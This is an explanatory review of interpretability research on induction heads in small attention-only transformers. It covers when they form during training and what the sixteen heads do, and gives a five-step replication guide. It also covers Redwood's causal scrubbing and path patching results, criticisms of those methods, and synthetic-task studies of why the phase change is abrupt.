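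Parts of the induction circuit begin to form in LM2, before the heads' scores rise. The heads that later become previous-token heads and induction heads start to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream, and some first-layer heads attend a little more to the previous token.

The previous-token scores of two first-layer heads then climb through LM3 and LM4. In LM4, two second-layer heads develop high prefix-matching scores and the in-context learning score improves. Hoogland and colleagues also tested their model on the *Harry Potter* passage that Olsson and colleagues had used. After LM4, the model was better at predicting the pieces of "Dursley" once the name had appeared, as in the original paper.

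The order of events, with previous-token heads first, therefore agrees with the proposed mechanism. The timing is also similar in tokens, since LM4 runs from 0.87 to 1.74 billion and the original small models went through their phase change at 1 to 3 billion. The timing differs much more in steps, with LM4 at 8,500–17,000 and the original phase change at about 1,000–3,000. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* found that the timing depends on batch size and context length. Both differ here by a large factor, so the agreement in tokens may be partly coincidence.

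How abrupt the change looks depends on what is measured. LM3 and LM4 together last about a billion tokens, a fifth of the run, and account for 0.58 of the 4.47 nats by which the loss falls. Almost 80% of the fall comes before them. The loss falls by 0.22 nats per thousand steps in LM2, 0.09 in LM3 and 0.05 in LM4, so the stage averages show a steady slowdown with no sign of the bump. These averages can miss a bump within a stage, and Hoogland and colleagues do mention a noticeable one after the LLC dips in LM3.

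*Replicating Induction Heads in Small Attention-Only Transformers and Other Architectures* seems to describe a similar dip and bump in a one-layer model trained for comparison. The dip falls between steps 400 and 900, or 41 to 92 million tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw no bump in their one-layer models, but they took snapshots 50 million tokens apart and could easily have missed one this early. So a bump in the loss is poor evidence of induction heads unless the head scores rise with it.

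Like the two-layer model, the one-layer model comes closest to the pair frequencies at step 900. It also starts to use positions and longer phrases at the same checkpoint as the two-layer model, so the early stages evidently do not need two layers. Elhage and colleagues found that finished models without attention layers predict from pairs of tokens and that one-layer models add skip-trigrams. A single two-layer model seems to go through much the same sequence during training.

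Hoogland and colleagues do not explain why the LLC falls in LM3 while the model is still improving, and they do not claim that changes in the LLC cause the heads to form. They call these experiments, and another set on a synthetic regression task, "case studies".

### What the sixteen heads do

Wang and colleagues then classified every head in the finished model. They mean-ablated each head, found the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most in a sample of training text, and checked what kind of pattern each token completed. They label each head by its layer and then its position in that layer, both counted from zero, so 1:7 is the last head of the second layer.

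Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend to the previous token, and 0:5 attends to the current one. The induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7. The other eleven heads mostly complete memorised phrases, which Wang and colleagues call multigrams. Three of these specialise in paired tokens, such as brackets, quotation marks, or "neither" and "nor". For head 1:5, 98% of the tokens whose predictions worsened most belonged to such pairs.

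The two induction heads differ slightly in function. Wang and colleagues estimated an LLC for each head separately by perturbing only that head's weights. On the general training text, 1:6 and 1:7 had nearly the same value at the end of training. On computer code from GitHub, the value for 1:6 was clearly higher, which suggested that its weights matter more there. The examples whose predictions worsened most when 1:6 was removed also contained more punctuation and special characters than those for 1:7. The published version, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), labels 1:6 "Punctuation/symbols" and 1:7 "Natural language". This evidence consists of the measurement on code and a selection of examples from one training run, so it probably supports no stronger claim than that 1:6 is partly specialised to code.

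Head 1:7 also formed several thousand steps before 1:6. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by removing one head at a time and tracking when the in-context learning score improved with only the other in place. The gap is several hundred million tokens, a large part of LM4. The apparent single jump in this model's score is therefore at least two overlapping jumps.

With ablation alone, head 1:6 would have been easy to miss. The damage from removing head 1:7 rises clearly during LM4, but the curve for 1:6 is much harder to distinguish from those of the phrase-completing heads. This is true for zero, mean and resample ablation.

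Another finding bears on the main alternative explanation of the phase change, that models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general. Head 1:5 closes brackets, and for nested brackets it comes to depend on phrase-completing heads in the first layer. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed those first-layer heads from the input of 1:5 only. Removing them raised the loss on nested brackets once the second circuit had formed. K-composition between the phrase-completing heads of the two layers increases during LM4, when the induction heads appear.

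So at least one other two-layer circuit develops in the same period. It may not affect the in-context learning score much, since most brackets close within a few dozen tokens and the score compares the 50th token with the 500th. But its existence makes the alternative explanation more plausible than it was in 2022.

### Other seeds, sizes and data

Wang and colleagues trained three more models with the same settings but different random starting weights. All of them developed both parts of the induction circuit.

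| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (main run) | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The head numbers are arbitrary, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training. Two of the four runs have two induction heads and the other two have one, so the number varies even when the architecture and data are the same. In each run, the number of induction heads equals the number of previous-token heads, but four runs are too few to conclude much from this. The split between code and natural language cannot occur in the runs with one induction head.

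The stages recur less reliably than the heads. Hoogland and colleagues report LM1 to LM4 in all five of their seeds, with LM5 splitting into two parts in three of them. Wang and colleagues report that some of their runs have no LM3, the stage in which the LLC falls, although the previous-token heads still form. The two papers used different settings to estimate the LLC, and the fall in LM3 is small (1.57, compared with a rise of 22.5 in LM2), so a slightly different estimate could remove it.

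Induction heads and the jump in the score also appear with different text, a far smaller vocabulary, a ninth as many attention weights and several random seeds, so they are not peculiar to Anthropic's models. But a retraining can reproduce all the curves without showing whether the heads work together in the way that Elhage and colleagues described. Checking this requires causal tests of the circuit, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran on its own two-layer models.

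*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) confirms the labels of the heads, but it should not count as an independent replication. It reanalyses the main Timaeus run and adds three seeds whose description matches the three from Wang and colleagues, so treating it as separate could count the same evidence twice.

Timaeus has since released many more models of this type on Hugging Face, grouped into collections. *Models: H* varies the number of heads per layer from 1 to 64 in powers of two, *Models: dm* (2024) varies the width from 8 to at least 512, and a third collection varies the number of layers. The 16-head model, *H16-dh32* (2024), comes with all its checkpoints up to step 75,000, 1.5 times the length of the published run. With such checkpoints, anyone can test, without training a model, how wide a model must be to form induction heads or whether more heads per layer lead to more induction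 heads.

The base model of these sweeps is Timaeus' *L2*. Its page lists 5.45 million parameters, 2.1 million more than the papers give, probably because the count accidentally includes two 1,024-by-1,024 attention masks. These fixed tables, which stop each position from attending to later ones, have 2.1 million entries in total.

Most recent retrainings have changed more than the model's size. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* kept the two attention-only layers but used synthetic sequences and computed the loss only on the last item of each. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* used text, but with Pythia models, which have feed-forward layers. When it altered the training data of a model with 14 million parameters, the induction scores of most heads moved in the same direction, by at most 0.1. In a model with 160 million parameters, some heads weakened while others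 grew stronger. A replication in anything larger than a toy model should therefore track all the heads, since one head's score can fall while the model's ability to copy stays the same.

### How to run a replication

Finding induction heads has become a standard exercise for people learning interpretability. Most of them use TransformerLens, a Python library that gives access to a transformer's internal activations. Timaeus used it to build its models. The library also includes small pretrained attention-only models, including the two-layer attn-only-2l. ARENA, a training programme for AI safety engineers, has a widely used set of exercises on the subject, and *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp* is an unofficial guide to them. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, a learner says a similar exercise took about eight hours, most of it spent on ARENA's material.

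These exercises mostly concern finished models. A replication that includes the phase change has five steps.

1. **Load or train the model.** For the heads alone, attn-only-2l is enough. For the phase change, the Timaeus settings are a good starting point: batches of 100 sequences, the AdamW optimiser, a constant learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.05. Since 50,000 steps took about six hours on one A100 graphics card, 25,000 should take about three, and that is well past the end of LM4 in the main run. A checkpoint takes up about 13 megabytes, so saving one every 100 steps needs only 3.4 gigabytes. It is worth training a one-layer model on the same data as a control, because it should form no induction heads.

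2. **Run repeated random tokens.** The input is a start marker, 50 random tokens and the same 50 again. In the first copy, the average loss cannot be much below the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is 8.5 nats for 5,000 tokens, and it is often higher because the model expects real text. In the second copy, it should drop sharply from the second token onwards. The first token of the copy stays unpredictable, since nothing announces the repetition. With a vocabulary of 5,000, about one sequence in five will contain some token twice within the first copy, which gives the head two places to look. Drawing the tokens without replacement avoids this.

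3. **Score the heads.** TransformerLens stores the attention pattern of the first layer under the name blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern, and that of the second under blocks.1. For previous-token heads, average the attention to the position one back. For induction heads, average the attention from the second copy to the position 49 back, not 50. The position 50 back holds the earlier copy of the current token itself, and a head that attends there is doing something else. This is the classic mistake, and it is in the literature too: the appendix by Hoogland and colleagues defines the score as attention to the first A, not to the B after it. In a two-layer model, one or two heads in the second layer should stand out clearly. Numbering also causes confusion, as the same appendix counts heads from one in a figure caption and from zero elsewhere.

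4. **Ablate them.** Replace the output of each head with its average and measure the loss on both copies. Removing an induction head should raise the loss on the second copy and leave the first almost unchanged. Removing a previous-token head should do the same in a full ablation, but not in a pattern-preserving one. If there are two induction heads, remove them together as well as separately. The remaining heads in the same layer serve as a comparison. A clear result shows that the model relies on these heads to repeat random tokens. It does not show what information passes between them.

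5. **Plot everything over the checkpoints.** The plot should include the two head scores, the training loss and the in-context learning score. The last of these has to come from ordinary held-out text of at least 500 tokens, since random tokens say nothing about how much context helps with real language. If the run resembles the Timaeus one, the previous-token score starts to rise first, and the prefix-matching score and the in-context learning score follow together.

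The choice of axis affects how sudden the change looks. LM4 takes up 17% of the main Timaeus run on a linear axis but only 8% on a logarithmic axis from step 10 to step 50,000, where it looks about twice as abrupt. Plotting against tokens on a linear axis makes it easier to compare runs with different batch sizes.

Some tutorials start with a natural prompt instead of random tokens. *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* uses the name "Alex Hart" followed by a second "Alex", after which the model should predict "Hart". This makes the behaviour easy to see, but the random-token test should follow.

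Building an attention head by hand is also useful preparation. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic published the original work, has exercises in writing out individual weights for simple algorithms. A hand-built induction circuit can also help check the scoring code, because its prefix-matching score should be close to 1.

The loss on the second copy has to be measured directly, because the number of heads above a cut-off doesn't reliably indicate how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head with a score above 0.3 as an induction head. It compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with models that have a dedicated copying component. On random sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads and the modified ones had 4, yet the modified models copied better.

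## Causal tests of the two-layer circuit

Redwood Research tested the circuit in two ways. One test replaced the heads' attention patterns with the exact patterns that the theory predicts, and the previous-token head scored 99%. The other, called causal scrubbing, kept only the information that the theory treats as relevant and scrambled the rest. The whole circuit scored only 35% on that test.

### Ideal attention patterns

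Adam Scherlis of Redwood describes the first test in a note published with the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues. Redwood's two-layer attention-only models reliably formed induction heads, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The researchers overwrote the attention pattern of one head, left the rest of the model alone, and compared the loss with the loss after ablating that head:

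$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ideal}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}} .$$

For example, if the intact loss is 3.00 nats and ablating the head raises it to 3.20, an ideal pattern that gives 3.002 recovers 99% of the difference.

For the previous-token head, the ideal pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference, so it hardly matters where else the real head attends. For the induction head, Redwood used a pattern that attends to the first token of the text and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This pattern recovered about 65% of the loss difference.

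The real induction heads also match on two tokens. After *A B C ... A B*, they attend to C because both A and B came before it. Adding these matches to the ideal pattern recovered another 10 points, leaving about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

Scherlis also reports that the weights have the structure Elhage and colleagues described, with K-composition dominating the induction head's QK circuit. The OV circuit copies the attended token, with some spillover to tokens of similar meaning.

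### How causal scrubbing works

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood introduced the second method in *Causal scrubbing* (2022). If information inside a model is irrelevant to a behaviour, replacing it with the corresponding information from another text chosen at random should not change the average loss. Researchers first state a hypothesis about which parts of the model matter and what they compute. The algorithm then works backwards from the output and makes all the replacements that the hypothesis allows. If the loss rises, the hypothesis omits information that matters to the behaviour.

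These replacements are resample ablations. To explain why Redwood preferred them to zeros or averages, the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model with a backup component that takes over when the main one outputs zero. Zeroing the main component would make it look useless, while resampling would show that the model depends on it.

Redwood applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, using texts of 300 tokens. From the attention patterns, the researchers identified head 0:0 as a previous-token head and heads 1:5 and 1:6 as induction heads. (The labels count layers and heads from zero, as in the Timaeus model, but these are different heads.)

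The tests measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. A token A qualified if adjusting pair-frequency predictions for the earlier text improved the predictions after A on average. The adjustment raised the logit of B by a constant $\beta$ for each earlier A followed by B, and lowered it by $\beta$ for each A followed by something else. For example, if B normally follows A 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 2, and B has followed A both times so far, its probability rises to 36%. Because tokens were chosen by their average improvement, the measured positions include many where induction gives the wrong answer.

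The test then had five steps.

1. Pair each text with one random other text.
2. Run the intact model on the first text. The average loss was 0.160.
3. Compute the outputs of both induction heads from the other text and leave everything else unchanged. The loss rose to 0.213, so the induction heads account for a difference of 0.053.
4. Restore the induction heads on the first text, but split their inputs into queries, keys and values. Compute the parts that the hypothesis calls important from the first text and the rest from the other text.
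5. Measure the new loss $L$ and calculate the share recovered, $(0.213 - L)/0.053$.

A loss of 0.160 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.85 for the correct token, which is implausibly high for such a small model on web text. Perhaps the average counted the excluded positions as zeros, which would shrink all the losses by the same factor and leave the percentages unchanged.

### The textbook circuit and its refinements

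In the sequence *lamp, frog, salt, lamp*, the textbook circuit makes three claims about the induction head at the second *lamp*:

- The value at *frog* depends only on the embedding of *frog*.
- The query depends only on the embedding of the current token, *lamp*.
- The key at *frog* depends only on what the previous-token head copied from the first *lamp*.

For the key, Redwood also took the previous-token head's attention pattern from the other text, because an ideal previous-token head would have the same pattern in every text.

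Tested separately, the value claim recovered 90% of the loss difference, the key claim 79% and the query claim 51%. All three together recovered 35%, for a loss of $0.213 - 0.35 \times 0.053 = 0.194$. Redwood had asked some of the original induction-head researchers to guess the results, and their guesses were roughly right, so they had not expected the circuit to be complete.

The researchers then refined the hypothesis several times. The table gives the percentage of the loss difference recovered by each version.

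| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. Add average first-layer attention | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Use the last three positions | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Treat three of them as attending to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| 5. Allow exceptions in the previous-token head | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

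The combined score is always within 1.5 points of the product of the three separate scores. For the textbook circuit, that product is $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.90 = 0.36$. The low combined score therefore mostly reflects errors in the separate parts, especially the query, and there is little sign that combining them adds further error.

The first refinement included the other first-layer heads. Many of them attend partly to the current token, so they add a transformed copy of its embedding to the residual stream. The induction heads can learn to read both this copy and the original. Redwood still took the first-layer attention patterns from the other text, so the induction heads could use only the typical effect of these patterns. This refinement alone raised the combined score from 35% to 62%.

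The second refinement let the queries and keys use the current token and the two before it. In *X A B ... X A*, the key at B can then include both X and A, and the query can match on both. This raised the score to 76%. Three positions were the fewest that gave nearly all the benefit.

The remaining problem was partly due to first-layer heads that attend to every copy of the current token. If "Democratic" occurs five times, such a head might give each copy a weight of 0.2. Its output is the same as if it gave the last copy a weight of 1, because all five embeddings are identical. But if the attention pattern comes from another text, those weights fall on unrelated words and the output changes completely. Heads 0:2 and 0:5 clearly attend to every copy, and 0:1 does to some extent.

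In the third refinement, Redwood stopped scrambling these three heads and the previous-token head when computing queries and keys. This recovered 91%, the highest score, but it is less informative about how the model works, because those four heads could be doing anything.

The fourth refinement replaced this with a more specific claim about the query. The researchers split the output of each of the three self-matching heads into the output it would produce if it attended only to the current token, plus an error term. They computed the error term from the other text, which treats the term as irrelevant. The query still recovered 97%, so the description of these heads is accurate enough for that purpose. The key returned to its score from the second refinement, and the total was 86%.

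The study's introduction gives 89% as the final result, a figure that comes from a fifth refinement described only in an appendix. This refinement covers cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend to the previous token. In "I've", for example, the head at "ve" skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and on "to" and full stops. Redwood sorted positions into typical and atypical, and took each attention pattern from a position of the same type.

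### Why 99% and 35% are compatible

The 99% result comes from Scherlis's test, which changed only the previous-token head's attention pattern and still let the induction head read from all the other first-layer heads. Causal scrubbing cut off those other sources for the queries, keys and values at the same time. A previous-token head can work exactly as described while the induction head also depends on other information.

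The two tests also treat lapses in the previous-token head differently. An ideal pattern has no lapses, but a pattern from another text might have one at the position of a match in the first text, causing the induction head to miss that match. Causal scrubbing can therefore penalise the previous-token head's lapses even if correcting all of them would hardly change the loss.

The percentages also have different denominators. Scherlis's 99% is relative to the damage from ablating the previous-token head, while the 35% is relative to the damage from scrambling both induction heads, measured on selected tokens. The standard baseline in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* is the loss when the model's predictions are randomly matched with the wrong answers. If that loss were 2 nats here, the same textbook circuit would recover $(2 - 0.194)/(2 - 0.160) = 98\%$. *Causal scrubbing* warns in the same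 appendix that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction.

Scherlis's 65% for the induction head is the more natural comparison, since it also comes from a test of whether matching on one token is enough. Matching on more tokens helped by a similar amount in both studies (10 points for Scherlis and 14 in causal scrubbing). This fits the corrected composition diagram from Elhage and colleagues. Saanum (2025) likewise found that some induction heads use the tokens before the matched one to choose between possible continuations.

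*Some common confusion about induction heads*, by a researcher who had worked at Redwood, argues that the two-head mechanism is probably the best short description of these heads. The researcher is unsure whether that description is mostly true with details missing or covers only a small part of what the heads do. The results for the keys favour the first reading, since the previous-token head alone recovered 79%, but the results for the query favour it much less.

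### A stricter test of the same model

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested what appears to be the same model again. Their method, path patching, is a simpler version of causal scrubbing in which each path from an input token to the output counts as important or unimportant, and unimportant paths receive input from another text chosen at random. They used 100,000 texts and included every token, not just those where induction tends to help.

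They also changed the measure. Causal scrubbing compared average losses, so improvements on some tokens could cancel out damage on others. Path patching compares the loss token by token:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{intact}}|}{\text{average of } |L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{intact}}|} .$$

One text mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. A patched model that is worse at induction does better on "Jazz". If the models were compared by average loss, this improvement would count in favour of the explanation, but here it counts as an error because the patched model behaves differently from the intact one.

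On this measure, the textbook circuit explained 28.2%. Letting the induction heads also read the first-layer heads' transformed copies of the same tokens raised this to 48.6%, and a window of three preceding tokens raised it to 55.2%. The improvements have the same order and direction as in the causal scrubbing results, although the scores are lower.

Much of the remaining gap came from a behavior that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". Besides induction, head 1:5 attends to tokens that are generally likely to be repeated, such as unusual names, regardless of the current token. This resembles the copying heads of one-layer models, except that here the same head does both jobs. Adding the paths needed for parroting raised the score to 73.5%.

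To check this interpretation, they measured the version with the three-token window on two subsets of tokens. On the tokens chosen for induction, its error was 0.219 nats against a baseline of 0.907, or 76% explained. On tokens that had appeared earlier and were not among the 200 most common, its error was 0.777 nats against a baseline of 1.444, or 46% explained. This difference is expected if the missing behaviour is a general tendency to repeat words. The percentages are approximate, because the same calculation for all tokens gives 44% rather than the reported 55.2%.

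The comparable hypothesis in causal scrubbing also scores 76%. The exact match is partly luck, because the two methods handle first-layer attention differently. Still, the match suggests that the lower scores in path patching are due in large part to including all tokens and perhaps not much to the stricter measure.

These results suggest that an induction head may have more than one function. A head can use K-composition to find the token after an earlier match while part of its attention goes to something else. Even a completely correct explanation of induction would then leave some of the head's effect unexplained.

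### Does the rule work for every token?

*How do induction heads actually work in transformers* also points out that an induction head in a small model may have only 32 dimensions in which to carry B to the last position, while the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens. Copying every token perfectly would therefore require very efficient compression.

To see how well this works, the researcher behind the post placed random pairs A B among other random tokens in a two-layer attention-only model from the TransformerLens library. The comparison was the same text with everything before the final A shuffled, so that B almost never followed A. The "induction strength" is the resulting increase in the log-odds of B:

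$$S = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{shuffled}}}{1-p_{\text{shuffled}}} .$$

The researcher calculated the average strength for each of the first 10,000 tokens of the vocabulary, using 256 sequences with the token as A and 256 with it as B. The strength varied greatly from token to token but was quite high for almost all of them, so the rule "works for any A and B" is a good approximation. However, tokens with unembedding vectors similar to B's also became more likely, by about half as much as B itself, which fits Scherlis's observation about similar tokens. This experiment varied only the inputs, so it does not show which part of the circuit causes the differences between tokens.

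### Criticisms of causal scrubbing

A hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and still be false. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) showed this using artificial programs with known workings. One program adds up a list of numbers and then mistakenly adds 2, so its error is always 2. The last number in the list is either −1 or 1. Under the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number, the test can replace it at random.

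Half of the time, the replacement equals the original number and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time, it lowers the sum by 2 and the error falls to 0. In the remaining quarter, it raises the sum by 2 and the error rises to 4. The average error is $0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 4 = 2$, the same as before, so the false hypothesis recovers 100%.

Scheurer and colleagues argue that such cancellation is more likely when a model performs poorly, because random changes have more room to improve its predictions. This is a concern for two-layer language models, which make many mistakes. Cancellation makes hypotheses look better than they are, so it is more of a problem for the high scores than for the 35%. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual examples, which later became part of the measure used in path patching.

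They also note that a vague hypothesis can pass easily. If the claim is only that a component sorts a list, the test cannot show which sorting algorithm the component uses. The third refinement of the induction circuit has a similar weakness because it scores 91% partly by leaving four heads unexplained.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood replied that causal scrubbing computes a strong prediction of a hypothesis, and that false hypotheses can make true predictions. He did not accept that the test is too strict, because a correct hypothesis should survive all the replacements it allows, but he was unsure how bad a middling score is. That uncertainty applies to the textbook circuit, which fails as a complete account but scores well above zero.

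The result also depends on the choice of replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, point out that two ablations can remove the same information but cause different amounts of damage, so the missing information alone cannot explain the extra damage from the worse one. An induction head run on another text may promote words from that text, which could be worse than if it did nothing. If a less damaging replacement had given a baseline loss of 0.200 instead of 0.213, and the scrubbed loss had stayed at 0.194, the textbook circuit would have recovered only 15%.

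### A different circuit in GPT-2

All these tests concern models that implement induction mainly by K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of a Q-composition version, which they call "pointer arithmetic". It finds B by shifting the position of the earlier A one place forward, and it does not need a previous-token head.

The shift is easiest to see if position $n$ is encoded by a point on a circle:

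$$p_n = (\cos \omega n,\ \sin \omega n) .$$

Rotating this point by the angle $\omega$ gives $p_{n+1}$. The dot product of $p_{n+1}$ with the vector for another position $m$ is $\cos(\omega(n+1-m))$, which is largest when $m = n+1$. A single circle would also match positions a full turn away, but several circles with different values of $\omega$ can rule these out. GPT-2 learns its position vectors, so the rotation would only be approximate.

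The small models of Olsson and colleagues could not do this, because their residual stream contains no position vectors for an OV circuit to copy. The Redwood model has the same restriction, so pointer arithmetic cannot explain why the textbook query recovered only 51%. According to the illustrated guide *Induction heads*, pointer arithmetic seems to form less easily than K-composition even where the architecture allows it, though much of this depends on the details of the model.

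Activation patching could distinguish the two implementations. With K-composition, the crucial first-layer output is at *frog* and contains the identity of the preceding token, whereas with pointer arithmetic it is at the second *lamp* and contains the position of the first. Researchers who look only for a previous-token head could therefore miss a working induction circuit in a model with position vectors in its residual stream.

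## Synthetic tasks and theory: when the change is abrupt

Induction heads form suddenly during training, and tests on a finished circuit cannot explain why. The cause is hard to study in language models trained on ordinary text, because they learn thousands of other patterns at the same time. Several groups have therefore trained small attention models on artificial sequences, where copying from the context is nearly the only thing to learn. They can then change one property of the data or the model and see how that affects the circuit's sudden formation.

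### A plateau at ln 2

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on short sequences, each containing two labelled items followed by a repeat of one of them. Given *lamp* 0 *frog* 1 *lamp*, for example, the model has to answer 0. The real items were images of handwritten characters, which a fixed image network turned into vectors. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising which label belongs to which item does not help the model.

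The standard version has 50 characters and five labels. There are $50 \times 49$ ordered choices for the first two items, two choices for the final item, and 16 ordered pairs of labels, since the researchers held back four of the 20 pairs for testing. This gives 78,400 training sequences.

A model that gives each of the five labels the same probability has a loss of $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats. The transformer soon reaches $\ln 2 = 0.69$ by learning to split its probability between the two labels in the context. The loss stays there for a long time, then suddenly drops to almost zero. Accuracy reaches 99.99%, and the model also works on new characters and the held-back label pairs. The second-layer heads start attending to the correct label during the drop, as in the phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw in language models.

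All eight second-layer heads developed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and removing any other single head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then removed all the second-layer heads except one. The strongest head reached about 98% accuracy by itself, and the other seven together reached roughly the same, a redundancy that removing one head at a time had not revealed.

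The extra heads speed up training. When the researchers left only one of the eight second-layer heads active from the start, each could learn the task, but the drop in loss came later. The first layer also had redundant heads. Each of its three previous-token heads was enough on its own to give at least one of the strongest induction heads better-than-chance accuracy.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

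To find the cause of the drop, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they overwrote chosen activations with the values that a perfect circuit would produce, while the rest of the model learned as usual. This shows how fast one part would learn if the others already worked, which ablation does not show.

They did this in a model with a single active induction head.

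| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| the previous-token attention pattern | everything else | much the same |
| the whole first layer | matching and copying | a sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | the first layer and matching | a short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
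| the first layer and copying | matching | close to a smooth exponential decline |
| the first layer and matching | copying | a smooth exponential decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the drop: the previous-token heads in the first layer, the QK circuit of the induction head, and its OV circuit, which does the copying. Earlier explanations focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

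They illustrate the idea with a toy model in which three quantities have to multiply to the right value. A version with three plain numbers is easy to work out. Let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Under gradient descent with very small steps, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc),$$

and likewise for $b$ and $c$. While $b$ and $c$ are close to zero, improving $a$ barely helps, so $a$ barely moves. Suppose that each number starts at 0.01 unless it is clamped at 1.

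| Numbers left to learn | Time until $abc = 0.1$ | Time until $abc = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| three | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| two | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| one | 0.1 | 2.3 |

In this toy model, which has no attention, the rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about two units of time in every case, and only the wait before it changes. A drop can therefore look abrupt mainly because the plateau before it is so long.

Knowing the parts also helps explain when the drop happens. Adding more kinds of item delayed it because matching took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected. Adding more labels also delayed it, but because copying took longer to learn, while matching was unaffected. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this on text.

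### When the data favour memorising

In that task, only copying from the context works. In language, memorised associations also help, and *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) studies a task where either method can work. Each sequence has eight labelled items followed by a target item to classify. Each class keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorise the labels. It can also find an item of the same class in the context and copy its label. The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a three-layer classifier. Tests with new classes show whether it has learned to copy, since it cannot have memorised their labels.

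The network was more likely to learn copying when the data had more classes, more variation within each class, and more examples of the target's class in the context. The first two make memorising harder, and the third makes copying easier to learn. When some training sequences had no useful example in the context, the network always memorised, because copying could no longer solve every case. Natural language falls between data that favours copying and data that favours memorising, with a few very common words and many rare ones. When class frequencies followed a similar pattern (the $k$th most common class appearing in proportion to $1/k$), the network memorised the common classes and copied for the rest.

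More classes thus favour the circuit here, whereas they delayed it in Singh and colleagues' work. The results are compatible because more classes make matching slower to learn, but they slow memorising even more when memorising is an option.

Reddy also saw a plateau. There are 32 labels in total but only eight in a typical context, so the model first learns to guess among those eight. To explain the jump that follows, he reduced the network to three numbers: $p$, how strongly each label attends to the item before it; $m$, how strongly the target attends to a label whose item matches; and $c$, how well the classifier recognises the label it receives. With $N$ labels in the context and $L$ overall, the loss is approximately

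$$\ln\!\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right),$$

$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad z' = c\,\frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+N}.$$

The parameter $m$ affects the loss only when $c$ is nonzero, and $p$ affects it only when both $c$ and $m$ are nonzero. When all three are zero, the loss is $\ln 32 = 3.47$ nats and only $c$ has a nonzero gradient. As $c$ grows, the loss falls towards $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats, the loss from guessing among the labels in the context. A larger $c$ also makes the loss more sensitive to $m$ and $p$, which then grow quickly. Reddy describes this as the loss going over a cliff.

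The initial slope for $c$ is $(L-N)/(L(2N+1))$ in size, or 0.044 for these values. It is zero if $L = N$, because every label then appears in every context, and guessing among the labels in the context is no better than guessing blindly. Reddy tested this case in the reduced three-number network, with its classifier still trained in full. Two of six runs learned to copy, and the other four drifted slowly to a worse solution. The full network was also unreliable when $L = N$. So in this task, the easy partial solution helps the circuit form. Reddy adds that models which share weights between input and output might not need this help, because their classifier can recognise the labels from the start.

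### Simpler predictors first

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Each training sequence has its own randomly chosen table of these probabilities, which the model has to estimate from the sequence itself. Most of their chains have only two or three different tokens.

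Suppose the tokens are A, B and C, the current token is A, and B has followed A four times out of five. The best estimate for B, ignoring a small correction for how the sequence starts, is

$$\frac{4 + 1}{5 + 3} = 0.625 .$$

The extra 1 and 3 in the bigram method come from the starting assumption that all tables are equally likely. The simpler unigram method counts how often B occurs anywhere. If B makes up 7 of the 20 tokens so far, this gives about 0.35.

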